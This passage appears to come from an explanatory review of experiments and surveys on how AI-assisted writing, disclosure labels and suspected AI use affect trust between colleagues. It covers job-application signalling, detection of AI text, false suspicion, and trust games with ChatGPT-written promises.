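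| Message | No label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The label clearly made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised, but it made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed. With only 33 to 36 people in each group, a rough calculation puts the true effect on a brag anywhere from a 0.3-point loss of warmth to a 0.8-point gain. The study therefore rules out the idea that AI use lowers a sender's perceived warmth by the same amount whatever the message, but it doesn't establish that AI makes a harsh message seem kinder. The results would look much the same if AI use slightly lowered warmth for every message and also made each message somewhat weaker evidence about its sender.

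By contrast, the label lowered John's average competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09, with no clear sign that the size of the drop depended on the message. Readers seem to have taken the label as direct evidence that John was not good with words, since weaker evidence of warmth can't explain a lower competence rating.

Participants' own explanations support that reading. Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 participants who had seen a label why John had used AI, and identified 145 reasons in their answers. The most common was that he needed help finding the right words (73), followed by the sensitive topic (30) and a lack of time (22). Only 11 were about laziness and 9 about not caring about the recipient. This is a much kinder view of AI users than Reif and colleagues found in their experiments on employees. It shows that a reader can think well of the sender's motives and still learn less from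 the message.

### Effort and trust

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that effort authenticates a message, because struggling to put gratitude into words shows that the gratitude is real. If so, people should trust a message more when they know it took more work, because they think its sender is more reliable. Bradley (2024) tested this without AI in *Real-effort and Communication* by varying the work behind a promise while keeping its words the same.

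The 204 participants played an online trust game between a sender and a recipient. The recipient started with 16 tokens and could split them evenly, ending the game, or pass them to the sender. Passing raised the total to 24, which the sender could split evenly or keep. Recipients were choosing between a certain 8 tokens and a chance of 12, so passing gave them more on average only if the sender was more than two-thirds likely to share. Before the recipient chose, the sender could send one fixed promise to share. To send it, senders had to drag 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20 on-screen sliders to the correct positions, depending on their group. Twenty sliders took about a minute of the eight-minute session.

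Among promises that took some work, each extra slider raised trust, measured as the share of recipients who passed their tokens, by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 12 points between 1 slider and 20. But senders who had worked harder were no more likely to keep their promises, and when Bradley asked recipients how likely senders were to share, their estimates didn't rise with effort either.

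Spence's theory explains why recipients' beliefs didn't change. Moving sliders is no harder for a liar than for an honest person, so it doesn't show whether the sender is honest. The theory doesn't explain why recipients passed their tokens more often anyway. Bradley suggests they were partly considering the sender's feelings, not just their own winnings. They may have been reluctant to disappoint someone who had gone to some trouble. On that view, effort earns goodwill even when it isn't evidence of honesty, and a colleague who uses a chatbot could lose some of it even if her message is just as informative as before.

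The evidence for this is thin. When the promises that took no work are included, the relation between effort and trust is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Bradley ran a second experiment with 103 participants, in which a random device sometimes made the sender's decision. More effort didn't increase trust, even when the sender kept control of the decision. Promises didn't increase trust at all, which contradicts the first experiment and many earlier studies. Bradley suspects that the random device confused people. The results are a reason to doubt that readers treat effort purely as evidence, but they don't establish what else effort does.

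### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

It is hard to check whether a manager's warm email was sincere, but a job application is easier to check because the applicant later does the job well or badly. Galdin and Silbert (2025) made use of this in *Making Talk Cheap*, their study of Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

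Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the task. Questions about how closely the proposal fitted the job counted double, and a near-copy of the same worker's other proposals got no credit on those questions. Scores ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

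In that period, proposals worked as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better to the job, and this held when Galdin and Silbert compared different proposals by the same worker. Workers with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, and employers were willing to pay more for them. A proposal scoring one standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149.

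By the spring of 2024, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only $14.85. Freelancer.com had introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that workers spent longer on scored lower. Proposal scores also stopped predicting which workers would earn five stars. The time spent on a proposal still predicted this almost as well as before. Careful applicants were therefore still a better choice, but employers could no longer recognise them by their writing.

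The proposals' scores became more spread out, so growing similarity between proposals does not explain this. Employers could still see which proposals were better, but they could no longer use that to identify better workers.

A comparison of two periods can't isolate the effect of AI, because other things also changed. For example, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. But the timing points to AI, since employers' response to good proposals began to weaken after ChatGPT's release and weakened further after the website added its own tool.

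To estimate what the loss of this signal does by itself, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. Its central assumption is that able workers find it easier to write a good proposal:

cost of writing = effort² / (2 × exp(ability))

Galdin and Silbert estimated from the data how much an extra minute of effort improved a worker's chances. In their model, a worker who spent longer than others for the same expected reward found the effort easier, and so was more able. Ability measured this way had a correlation of 0.55 with proposal scores. Country, reputation on the site and speed of applying explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had little besides the proposal to judge ability by.

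They then simulated the same market with proposals that revealed nothing. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, because workers could compete only on price, and the cheaper workers tended to be less able. Employers gained slightly, since the lower wages more than made up for the weaker hires. The able workers bore most of the loss, like the caring manager in the earlier example.

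These figures describe an extreme case, because employers in the simulation put no value on a good proposal, while employers in 2024 still put some value on one. The model's "ability" is also inferred from the time people spent on applications rather than tested, so anyone who spent longer because they were new and anxious would count as able.

Employers can look for other evidence, as the caring manager did. According to Vaccari, Cui and colleagues found that employers relied more on work histories as written applications became less informative. But *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a firm that gives more weight to experience may turn away inexperienced applicants who would have done the job well. A new employee has the same problem, because colleagues who discount her emails have no long record to judge her by.

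### When AI makes writing more informative

However, unaided writing is also an imperfect measure of the sender's qualities. It partly reflects how well the sender knows the language, how tired they were, and whether anyone taught them to write a business email. If AI removes these influences, the reader might see the sender's real qualities more clearly.

Suppose two engineers report on the same fault. One has ideas worth 8 out of 10 but loses 3 points for poor English. The other has ideas worth 5 and writes perfectly, so their reports look equally good. A tool that only corrects the English raises the first report to 8 and leaves the second at 5, so their manager can now tell which engineer understands the fault better. A tool that also supplies ideas might raise both reports to 8, and she again couldn't tell who understands it better.

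Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, put this into a model in which a sender writes a pitch to persuade a reader of his expertise:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

Whether AI helps the reader depends mainly on who gets the bigger boost. In the model, the covariance between expertise and boost is positive when experts gain more from AI and negative when nonexperts do. The reader's average squared error is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch, so ρ² is the share of the reader's uncertainty that the pitch removes. The table shows the results when expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2.

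| Situation | Share of uncertainty the pitch removes |
|---|---|
| No AI | 50% |
| AI boost unrelated to expertise | 25% |
| Nonexperts gain more (covariance −1) | 0% |
| Experts gain more (covariance +1) | 67% |

Even when AI helps experts and nonexperts equally, it halves what the reader learns, because she can't tell how much of a good pitch came from the chatbot. She ends up better informed than before only if AI helps experts considerably more, which in this example means a covariance above about 0.62.

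In the experiment in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each pitch unaided and could then improve it with ChatGPT. 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in those fields read eight pitches each and estimated the chance that each writer had real experience. These readers knew which writers had had access to ChatGPT.

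Access to ChatGPT made the pitches look slightly better, but the evaluators' average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without it. The true share was half. With ChatGPT, evaluators were less certain who the experts were, and were willing to pay an average of $39.37 for further evidence such as a background check, up from $37.27.

Cowgill and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 4% to 9%, but the result depends on how they measure it. The average squared error was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger increases appear when they use logarithms, which measure errors proportionally. Evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. They could distinguish experts from nonexperts slightly better than chance, but they were so overconfident that they would have had a lower squared error, 0.25, if they had ignored the pitches and always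 answered "50%", since half the writers were experts.

The overall covariance was slightly negative (−0.012) and not quite statistically significant, but it combined two opposite results. ChatGPT helped nonexperts more among writers from English-speaking countries (−0.034) and experts more among writers from other countries (+0.056). Evaluators also judged the expertise of writers in the second group more accurately when those writers could use ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the field's English terms even if their general English is weak, and can use them to get better text from ChatGPT. A nonexpert with weak English lacks both the terms and the general fluency. The study compared writers by country rather than by tested English ability, but the result supports the reply that AI can reveal knowledge hidden by poor English.

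Other research suggests the kind of help matters. Vaccari cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which a writing aid that didn't generate text helped applicants get jobs, with no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired. Correcting an applicant's English makes her knowledge easier to see, but generating her whole letter can hide gaps in it.

The effect of AI also depends on the sender's purpose. Galdin and Silbert argue that AI damages communication when people write to persuade, because everyone then uses it to look as good as possible, but improves communication when people write to inform. Much office email is meant to inform, such as an engineer's report on a fault, although an engineer who caused the fault also has a reason to persuade.

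## What happens when AI use is not disclosed

Most work messages include no note on how the sender wrote them. Recipients often don't realise that AI might have been involved, and when they try to guess, they guess poorly. Senders can therefore use AI without losing trust, and recipients sometimes distrust people who wrote every word themselves.

### How many people keep quiet

In the largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57% of employees said they had presented AI-generated content as their own or avoided revealing that they had used AI at work. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School. But the figure doesn't distinguish between people who did either thing once and people who do both every day. It is also becoming dated, because the survey ran from November 2024 to January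 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

Newer American surveys suggest less concealment. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) reports that 32.5% of 2,037 working adults surveyed for the software company WalkMe admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that nearly 80% of 1,006 knowledge workers surveyed in the spring of 2026 said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers. Both companies sell workplace software, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

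The surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a person can be open about using AI in general and still not mention it in a particular email. In Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025), Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier, says all his employees know he writes with AI but he doesn't disclose it every time. Foster could truthfully tell Atlassian that he is open about using AI, but an employee reading one of his messages would still have to guess whether he had used it there.

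The fall in WalkMe's figure is also ambiguous. Workers may be disclosing more, or they may now consider an AI-written paragraph their own work and so see nothing to admit. Some may also not disclose their AI use because they are unsure of the rules. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

Workers who use AI also have a selfish reason not to disclose it. In an experiment by Atlassian, 961 knowledge workers read the same email summarising a business proposal, with a short note on how a colleague had completed the work. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project when the note disclosed AI use than when it didn't mention AI. Giving a good reason helped a little, as 51% would recommend a colleague who said AI had helped to support the team and the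 client, compared with 43% for one who said it had saved time. Both percentages were still lower than when the note didn't mention AI.

This is a much larger penalty than JT suffered for his AI-assisted work email, although both messages were practical. It fits the suggestion that people react worse when a sender volunteers that they used AI than when a researcher reveals it. Participants who said their teams celebrated AI use hardly penalised disclosure, and rated AI users as more efficient. But Atlassian didn't assign people to those teams, and AI enthusiasts may have chosen to work in them.

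### Telling AI text from human text

Not disclosing AI use protects the sender only if the recipient can't detect it. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman examined the cues readers use to guess whether AI wrote a text. Readers took first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, but these were just as common in AI-written self-descriptions. Some other cues were useful, but the misleading ones cancelled out much of the benefit. The researchers could exploit readers' reliance on such cues to produce AI text that readers found more human than text by real people.

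Readers who apply these standards would believe that the manager wrote a chatbot's "I was so proud of you, and I hope your family is too", but they might doubt that she wrote a stiff note of her own with no "I" in it.

Knowing how a sender normally writes may help colleagues only a little in recognizing AI-written messages. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) examined this at Zapier, using a chatbot trained on the emails, Slack messages and public statements of the company's CEO, Wade Foster. The researchers collected questions from 105 employees, had both Foster and the chatbot answer them, and asked employees to say which answers came from which. Employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

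Years of reading Foster's messages barely improved employees' accuracy, which Harvard Business Review reports was 62% for those who had been at Zapier for about three years or more and 58% for newer ones. Foster never thought the bot's answers sounded unlike him, but he sometimes disagreed with them. The bot had copied his style better than his opinions. This is awkward for employees, who can check the style against his old messages but may have no way to check the opinion.

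At 59% accuracy, most of a reader's suspicions will be wrong if AI wrote only a small share of her messages. Suppose she is right 59% of the time about both AI-written and human messages, and AI wrote 20 of the 100 messages she receives. She will correctly suspect about 12 of the 20 and wrongly suspect about 33 of the other 80, so only about a quarter of her suspicions will be correct. If AI wrote half the messages, 59% would be correct.

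Readers' accuracy could have risen or fallen since these tests. Models have improved since 2024, but readers have also had more practice with AI-written prose.

Employees at Zapier rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, even when Foster had written them. This alone doesn't show that the belief lowered the ratings, because a vague answer could have seemed unhelpful and also led employees to suspect AI. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with members of the public, using real answers by chief executives and AI imitations. Participants rated the answers labelled as AI less helpful, whoever had written them. So the label alone can lower a rating, although vague writing may still have caused some of the suspicion at Zapier.

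### Suspected use and actual use

When readers guess this badly, the people they suspect of using AI are largely not the people who use it. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) separated actual use from suspected use in live conversations. The researchers paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. They randomly gave each person either Google's smart replies or no suggestions, and nobody could see whether their partner had them. Smart replies made up 14.3% of all messages.

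Afterwards, participants rated how cooperative their partner had been and how close they felt to them. They also read a definition of smart replies and estimated how often their partner had used them. Participants who suspected more use rated their partner as less cooperative and more domineering, and felt less close to them. But when partners actually used more smart replies, participants rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

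Hohenstein and colleagues used the random assignment of the tool to measure the effect of actual use, a method called instrumental variables. Comparing heavy users with light ones could have misled them, because someone who accepts many suggestions may be friendlier or lazier to begin with. Suppose that partners with the tool use it for 20% of their messages, partners without it use it for none, and the first group receives ratings 2 points higher on average. Because the tool was assigned at random, the difference in ratings must come from having it. If having the tool matters only because people use it, each percentage point of use raises the average rating by 0.1 points (2 ÷ 20).

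The method gives a causal estimate, but only for the way participants used smart replies in the study. Hohenstein and colleagues excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked on smart replies instead of holding a conversation. The result therefore applies to moderate use of short, mostly cheerful suggestions, and provides little evidence about a manager whose chatbot writes whole paragraphs.

The finding about suspicion is weaker evidence because participants weren't randomly assigned to suspect their partners. A partner who gives curt, evasive replies may seem both uncooperative and robotic. Hohenstein and colleagues still found the association after controlling for how much each partner had actually used the tool, but curtness could still explain both impressions. The experiments with labels make it likely that suspicion itself does some harm, though this study can't show how much.

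The two results can both hold because suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22), so use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion (0.22²). Some participants may not have thought about AI until the researchers asked. In terms of the first section's sum, a partner who used smart replies got the gain from better text, *G*, while hardly raising *p*, the chance of the penalty. A vignette experiment would have missed that gain and found only the loss.

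### Who is wrongly suspected, and what it costs

People who write without AI can still be penalized if readers suspect they used it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed people press releases supposedly written by freelancers and asked whether AI had generated them. People had written all of the press releases, so every suspicion was false. The researchers had edited half by hand to sound more like AI, replacing common words with rarer ones and adding wordy descriptions. In an advertisement for a game, for example, they changed "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers".

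Participants took between 35% and 42% of the texts to be AI-generated, depending on whose name and photograph appeared above them.

| Supposed writer | Share of texts suspected |
|---|---|
| White woman | 35.3% |
| White man | 42.2% |
| Black man | 37.2% |
| White man | 40.2% |
| East Asian man | 42.0% |
| White man | 35.1% |

Each pair of rows comes from a separate experiment with about 270 to 330 participants. Readers were more suspicious of men than of women, but only when the text had the AI-like edits. The difference between Black and white writers was small and could be due to chance. The difference between East Asian and white writers was significant in a simple comparison, but not after Kadoma and colleagues accounted for writing style, so it is suggestive at best. They propose that readers may see men and East Asians as keen on technology, or assume that a writer with an East Asian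 name needs help with English.

The researchers told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, so people probably suspect AI use less often in ordinary life. The study is therefore more relevant to an office where people already talk about who uses a chatbot than to one where the subject has never come up.

Participants who were sure that a person had written the text put their likelihood of hiring the writer at around 75 out of 100, compared with around 40 among those who were sure that it was AI. The drop was about the same for every group. As at Zapier, some of the effect may run the other way, with participants disliking a text and blaming AI for its faults. The hiring decision was also hypothetical.

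Still, a group that comes under suspicion more often fares worse overall, even if everyone suspected is treated the same. If the whole 35-point drop were due to suspicion, the gap of about 7 percentage points in how often men and women are suspected would lower men's average by 2.4 points relative to women's (0.07 × 35). That average loss is small, but it falls entirely on the people wrongly suspected, who each lose far more.

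It is hard to see how writers suspected of using AI could prove that they hadn't. When participants explained their judgements, some treated grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a human writer. Adding a typo to look authentic will therefore reassure some readers and make others more suspicious. Kadoma and colleagues consider tools that record how much of a document came from AI, but point out that writers may feel monitored and that the record could count against them.

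False suspicion also weakens the incentive to avoid AI. In the first section, the manager's chatbot note was worth 6 points more than her own, but she lost 15 if the employee believed she had used AI. Suppose the employee is as accurate as the readers at Zapier, and suspects 59% of AI-written notes and 41% of human ones. The manager's expected penalty is then 8.9 points for the chatbot note and 6.2 for her own. Using the chatbot adds only 2.7 points of penalty, so she still gains 3.3 points overall. If the employee could always tell, the manager would lose 9 points by using it.

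In this example, she gains from secrecy unless someone exposes her, but everyone would be better off if the employee never had to wonder whether she used AI. A colleague who refuses to use AI on principle loses the same 6.2 points for notes she writes herself, without getting any of the benefits of using it.

### When some people use AI and others don't

Suspected AI use may reduce trust most when only some people use AI. In 2019, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues ran three experiments on whether people trust Airbnb hosts less if they believe AI wrote the hosts' profiles. Participants mistrusted those hosts only when they thought the profiles were a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. One plausible reason is that when every host uses AI, readers learn nothing about a particular host from it, but when only some do, those hosts seem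 to have chosen to avoid effort that others made.

Most offices now also have a mix of AI-assisted and unassisted communication. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) tested whether the effect from the Airbnb experiments extends to video calls. They showed 2,000 Americans six clips of about 40 seconds each, in which people talked about someone they knew. Half of the stories were lies.

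The clips appeared in a Microsoft Teams window in one of three forms. Some were the original recordings. Others had smoother skin, better lighting and a virtual background. In the rest, an animated avatar resembling the speaker replaced the picture. Each participant in one group saw only one form, while those in the other group saw two clips of each form. After every clip, participants judged whether the speaker was lying, how confident they were in that judgment, and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. Confidence and trustworthiness scores run from 0 to 1.

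| What participants saw | Trustworthiness | Judged truthful | Correct judgements | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One form only** | | | | |
| Original | 0.510 | 59.9% | 52.3% | 0.56 |
| Retouched | 0.504 | 58.1% | 51.1% | 0.57 |
| Avatar | 0.485 | 61.5% | 54.1% | 0.55 |
| **All three forms** | | | | |
| Original | 0.499 | 59.7% | 54.1% | 0.57 |
| Retouched | 0.477 | 57.6% | 52.2% | 0.56 |
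| Avatar | 0.419 | 57.7% | 53.4% | 0.53 |

Avatars lowered trustworthiness ratings by 0.025 when participants saw nothing else, and by 0.080 when they also saw real faces. The larger drop is about a third of a point on the original five-point scale, or 0.3 standard deviations. The smaller drop is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance, and Navajas Fernández and colleagues had doubled their sample after examining the first 1,000 responses. Retouching made a small but significant difference in the group that also saw real faces and none in the other group.

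Judgements became less trusting but no less accurate. Participants believed speakers with avatars about as often as speakers with faces, and caught about as many of their lies. However, accuracy had little room to fall, because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could earn an extra $2 by judging at least five of the six clips correctly, and 289 did, compared with about 219 expected from guessing. The study could reliably detect changes in accuracy of 3 to 5 percentage points, but not of 1 or 2.

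Avatars changed how people judged whether speakers were lying. When asked about the last clip, 42% of those who had seen an original recording said they had relied on the speaker's gaze, compared with 17% of those who had seen an avatar. With avatars, people paid more attention to the voice and to whether the story was specific and consistent. Earlier research has found that gaze and facial expression are poor guides to lying, which would explain why losing them did not reduce accuracy. People in the mixed group still felt less sure of their judgements when they could not see the speaker's face.

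A speaker can therefore lose listeners' trust without losing credibility. An employee might believe the delivery date a colleague gives through her avatar and still feel less inclined to confide in her. That loss of trust may be tolerable for a team that mostly exchanges facts.

The experiment is better evidence about groups where only some people use AI than about hidden AI use, because the avatars were obvious to everyone. One participant called people who use them "social snipers" who hide behind anonymity. Retouching was harder to notice and reduced trust in the speaker much less. The larger drop in the mixed group may also come partly from comparison, since a cartoon looks stranger straight after a real face, regardless of what viewers think of the person using it. An AI-written email doesn't stand out from other emails in this way.

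The participants were also judging strangers and could not check their stories, whereas colleagues can often check a claim, for example that a delivery arrived. Participants could earn money for spotting lies, but their judgments of how trustworthy a speaker was had no consequences.

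## Whether people act on the lower trust they report

The rating studies show that people often think less of a colleague who uses AI. But readers lose nothing by rating a sender 4 instead of 5 on a questionnaire, whereas they can lose money or a client by relying on someone who lets them down. Trust games can show whether people also treat an AI user differently when they have something to lose.

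### A bet on another person's honesty

Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, used a game with two players, A and B. A can choose £1.25 for each player, or she can rely on B. If she relies on him, he can betray her, which earns him £3.50 and leaves her with nothing. Or he can act honestly by rolling a die, which earns him £2.50, £1 less than betrayal, but gives her a 5/6 chance of £3.

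Let *r* be the chance that B rolls. If A relies on him, her average winnings are

*r* × 5/6 × £3 = £2.50 × *r*

This is more than £1.25 only if *r* is above one half. A risk-neutral A, who cares only about her average winnings, should therefore rely on B only if she thinks he is more likely than not to roll, while a cautious A would need a higher probability.

The die also prevents an A who ends up with nothing from knowing whether B betrayed her or rolled an unlucky number. The same problem arises in offices, where a colleague who misses a deadline may have been idle or had a sick child.

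Many people keep promises they make to strangers, and many of those strangers rely on them to do so. If both players cared only about money, B would never roll and A would never rely on him. A promise from B would change nothing, because it costs him no money to make or break.

### Promises written by ChatGPT

Bogliacino and colleagues divided 1,082 people into three groups of about 180 pairs each. In one group, players couldn't communicate. In another, B could write A a message before she decided. In the third, B could write his own message or choose one of five ChatGPT-written promises to roll. Both players knew these promises were available, but A didn't know whether B had used one.

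The researchers had chosen promises that readers often mistook for human writing. One ended "You have my word on this", and 77% of readers in a preliminary test thought a person had written it.

| | No messages | Human messages | ChatGPT's promises available |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rolled | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Average value to A of relying on B | £1.14 | £1.66 | £1.89 |
| A relied on B | 42% | 56% | 51% |
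| B promised to roll | – | 56% | 82% |
| B rolled after promising | – | 79% | 78% |
| B rolled without promising | – | 49% | 64% |
| A relied on B after a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| A relied on B without a promise | – | 49% | 27% |

Without messages, relying on B led to a slight loss on average. With messages it led to a gain, and ChatGPT's promises increased that gain, mainly because more players made a promise and they kept it just as often. Bogliacino and colleagues found no sign that dishonest players preferred ChatGPT's words to their own, although they had expected this. In the third group, players kept 78% of ChatGPT's promises and 79% of those they had written themselves.

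The A players didn't fully recognise this honesty. They estimated that 57% of the players who made a promise in the third group would roll, compared with 63% in the group with only human messages, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Still, because promises were more common, the overall share of A players who relied on B did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the experiment is too small to show that trust was equal. By a rough calculation, the true effect of making ChatGPT's promises available could be anywhere from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 5.

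Most of the small drop came from A players relying less on people who made no promise. If they had relied on those people 49% of the time, as in the group with only human messages, overall trust would have been about 56% in both groups. When a promise takes one click, failing to send one looks suspicious. A manager who doesn't congratulate her staff may face the same problem once everyone knows how easy it would have been.

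This suspicion was excessive. Of the 33 B players in the third group who made no promise, 21 rolled, so relying on them would have earned an A player about £1.60 on average, more than the safe £1.25. A missing promise had become weaker evidence of dishonesty. Players who promised were 30 percentage points more likely to roll than those who didn't when messages were human, but only 14 points more likely when ChatGPT's promises were available. Yet A players gave a promise more weight than before. With only 33 players making no promise, this may be partly chance.

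### Open and hidden help with writing

Players in the A role in that experiment could only guess whether ChatGPT had written a particular promise. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two online studies, with 1,637 participants in total, in which people played a trust game for money. Before the game, some participants could write a message, with or without an AI assistant, to win the other player's trust. The researchers varied whether readers learned of the AI help and whether writers expected them to. AI help had little or no effect on trust, even when readers knew about it.

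Participants with AI help also wrote their messages faster, so they gained more trust per minute of writing, whether or not they expected readers to find out. Trust per minute can rise without readers trusting the writer any more. If two messages each persuade a reader to hand over £5, but one took four minutes to write and the other took two, the second writer gained twice as much trust per minute even though both readers showed the same trust.

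These studies measured trust through both ratings and money. If people simply exaggerate their distrust when answering questions, the ratings should have fallen while the payments stayed the same. The abstract reports little or no effect on trust without distinguishing the two measures. The conflict with *The transparency dilemma*, in which disclosure lowered trust in all thirteen experiments, may therefore come partly from differences between the situations studied, and not just from the use of money. A player who receives a message before a trust game knows it is meant to persuade her. She has less reason to feel cheated by AI help than an employee who took his manager's praise as a spontaneous kindness.

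When readers don't know that a writer used AI, its use can increase the amount of money they entrust to the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 802 British readers 20p in each of four rounds. Readers saw a paragraph of political opinion and decided how much of the 20p to send its writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They sent an average of 1.56p more, or about 8% of the 20p, to writers whose paragraphs were AI-assisted.

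The increase depended on how much AI had changed the impression the writer made. In an earlier part of the project, other readers had rated each writer's own paragraph and an AI version that the writer had approved. The AI versions made the writers seem more confident, better informed and better educated. Readers in the trust game sent 0.58p more when AI had changed these impressions little, and 2.49p more when it had changed them a lot.

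Both kinds of paragraph came from the same pool of writers, so greater honesty among AI users can't explain the extra trust. That extra trust, measured in pence, is the gain from better text, *G*, in the first section's sum. It benefits the writer but can harm a reader who relies on someone because they seem knowledgeable. In Bogliacino and colleagues' game, by contrast, ChatGPT's promises came with more honest behaviour, so readers who relied on them usually did well.

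AI editing lowered players' earnings in trust games in Dempsey's (2026) Princeton thesis, *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT*. Players exchanged messages before a series of games. In one condition, AI edited the messages for tone and clarity, and in another it summarised them and pointed out how both players could benefit. Editing lowered earnings most in prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray, and where the temptation to betray was strong. Summaries made no overall difference.

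Lower earnings could mean that players trusted less or betrayed more, so earnings don't directly measure trust. In an exploratory analysis, Dempsey also found that both kinds of help raised earnings when the original messages were in poor English. This fits Cowgill and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT could make expertise easier to recognise among writers from countries where English isn't the main language.

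### When AI makes the decision

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studies AI that makes decisions for people rather than helping them write. In the main experiment, 2,905 participants played five kinds of game for money. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT sometimes chose on behalf of a participant, who still received the winnings.

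In the trust game, the first player could send two units of money to the second. The amount tripled on the way, and the second player decided how much to return. 74% of participants sent the money when a human would make that decision, compared with 62% when ChatGPT would. Participants therefore still treated AI differently when they could lose money.

Some of this caution was sensible, because ChatGPT tended to return little. But people were also cautious where ChatGPT was reliable. In a game called the stag hunt, both players earn most if both cooperate. ChatGPT always cooperated, so participants earned 8 units if they cooperated too and 5 if they didn't. They cooperated 76% of the time with a human and 70% of the time with ChatGPT.

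The second player also returned less money when ChatGPT, rather than the first player, had decided to send it (2.35 units, compared with 2.55). Fear of betrayal can't explain this, because the first player had already sent the money and the second had nothing left to fear. People seem to feel they owe less to someone who let software decide to trust them. Participants said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person.

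Hidden delegation had no such effect. Some participants knew that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT but couldn't find out whether they had. They treated these partners much as they treated humans, even though they expected many people to delegate. Players handed over about 41% of decisions, for which the first section's calculation would predict a drop in trust of about 5 points (0.41 × 12). Knowing that people in general use AI may therefore do less harm than the calculation implies, and most of the harm may come from learning that a particular person used it.

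*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments on people's reactions to AI, describes several in which disclosing the use of AI changed what people did in real markets. In a field experiment by Xu and colleagues on a truck-sharing platform, drivers were 11% less likely to respond when a voice chatbot began its call by saying it was an AI. Adding fillers such as "um" to its speech reduced this drop. Keppeler found that job candidates were less interested in public-sector jobs after learning that AI had identified them as candidates. AI made the calls in the first study and chose whom to approach in the second, so in both it did more than polish a person's words.

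Irlenbusch also gives the example of art auctions run by Lane and colleagues, in which buyers on average offered nearly the same for AI-made and human-made art. But people who liked technology paid more for art they knew AI had made, while those hostile to AI more strongly preferred human work. Players in a trust game with no average effect could be split in a similar way, as managers were in Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment.

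### Why ratings and behaviour can differ

People may sincerely report lower trust and still act as before, because a decision changes only if trust falls below the level it requires. In Bogliacino and colleagues' game, a risk-neutral player A needs to think B at least 50% likely to roll before she relies on him. A fall in her estimate from 80% to 65% would not change her decision, but a fall from 60% to 45% would. The average estimate after a promise was 57% with ChatGPT available and 63% without it, both above that level. The required level also depends on the alternative. If A could take a safe £2 instead of £1.25, she would need to think B at least 80% likely to roll, so even a small doubt about a partner she had been nearly certain of could change her decision.

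In many offices, the stakes are low and employees have no convenient alternative to working with someone they trust less. An employee who doubts his manager's warmth will still send her the figures she asked for. His lower trust may show only when he has to decide whether to admit a mistake.

Ratings and games also measure different things. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a study in which participants reported whether they trusted an AI system's information and also played a trust game with it. They knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so someone could reasonably believe everything it told them and still not send it any money. Similarly, an employee can think that his manager's congratulation was insincere and still expect her to pay his bonus.

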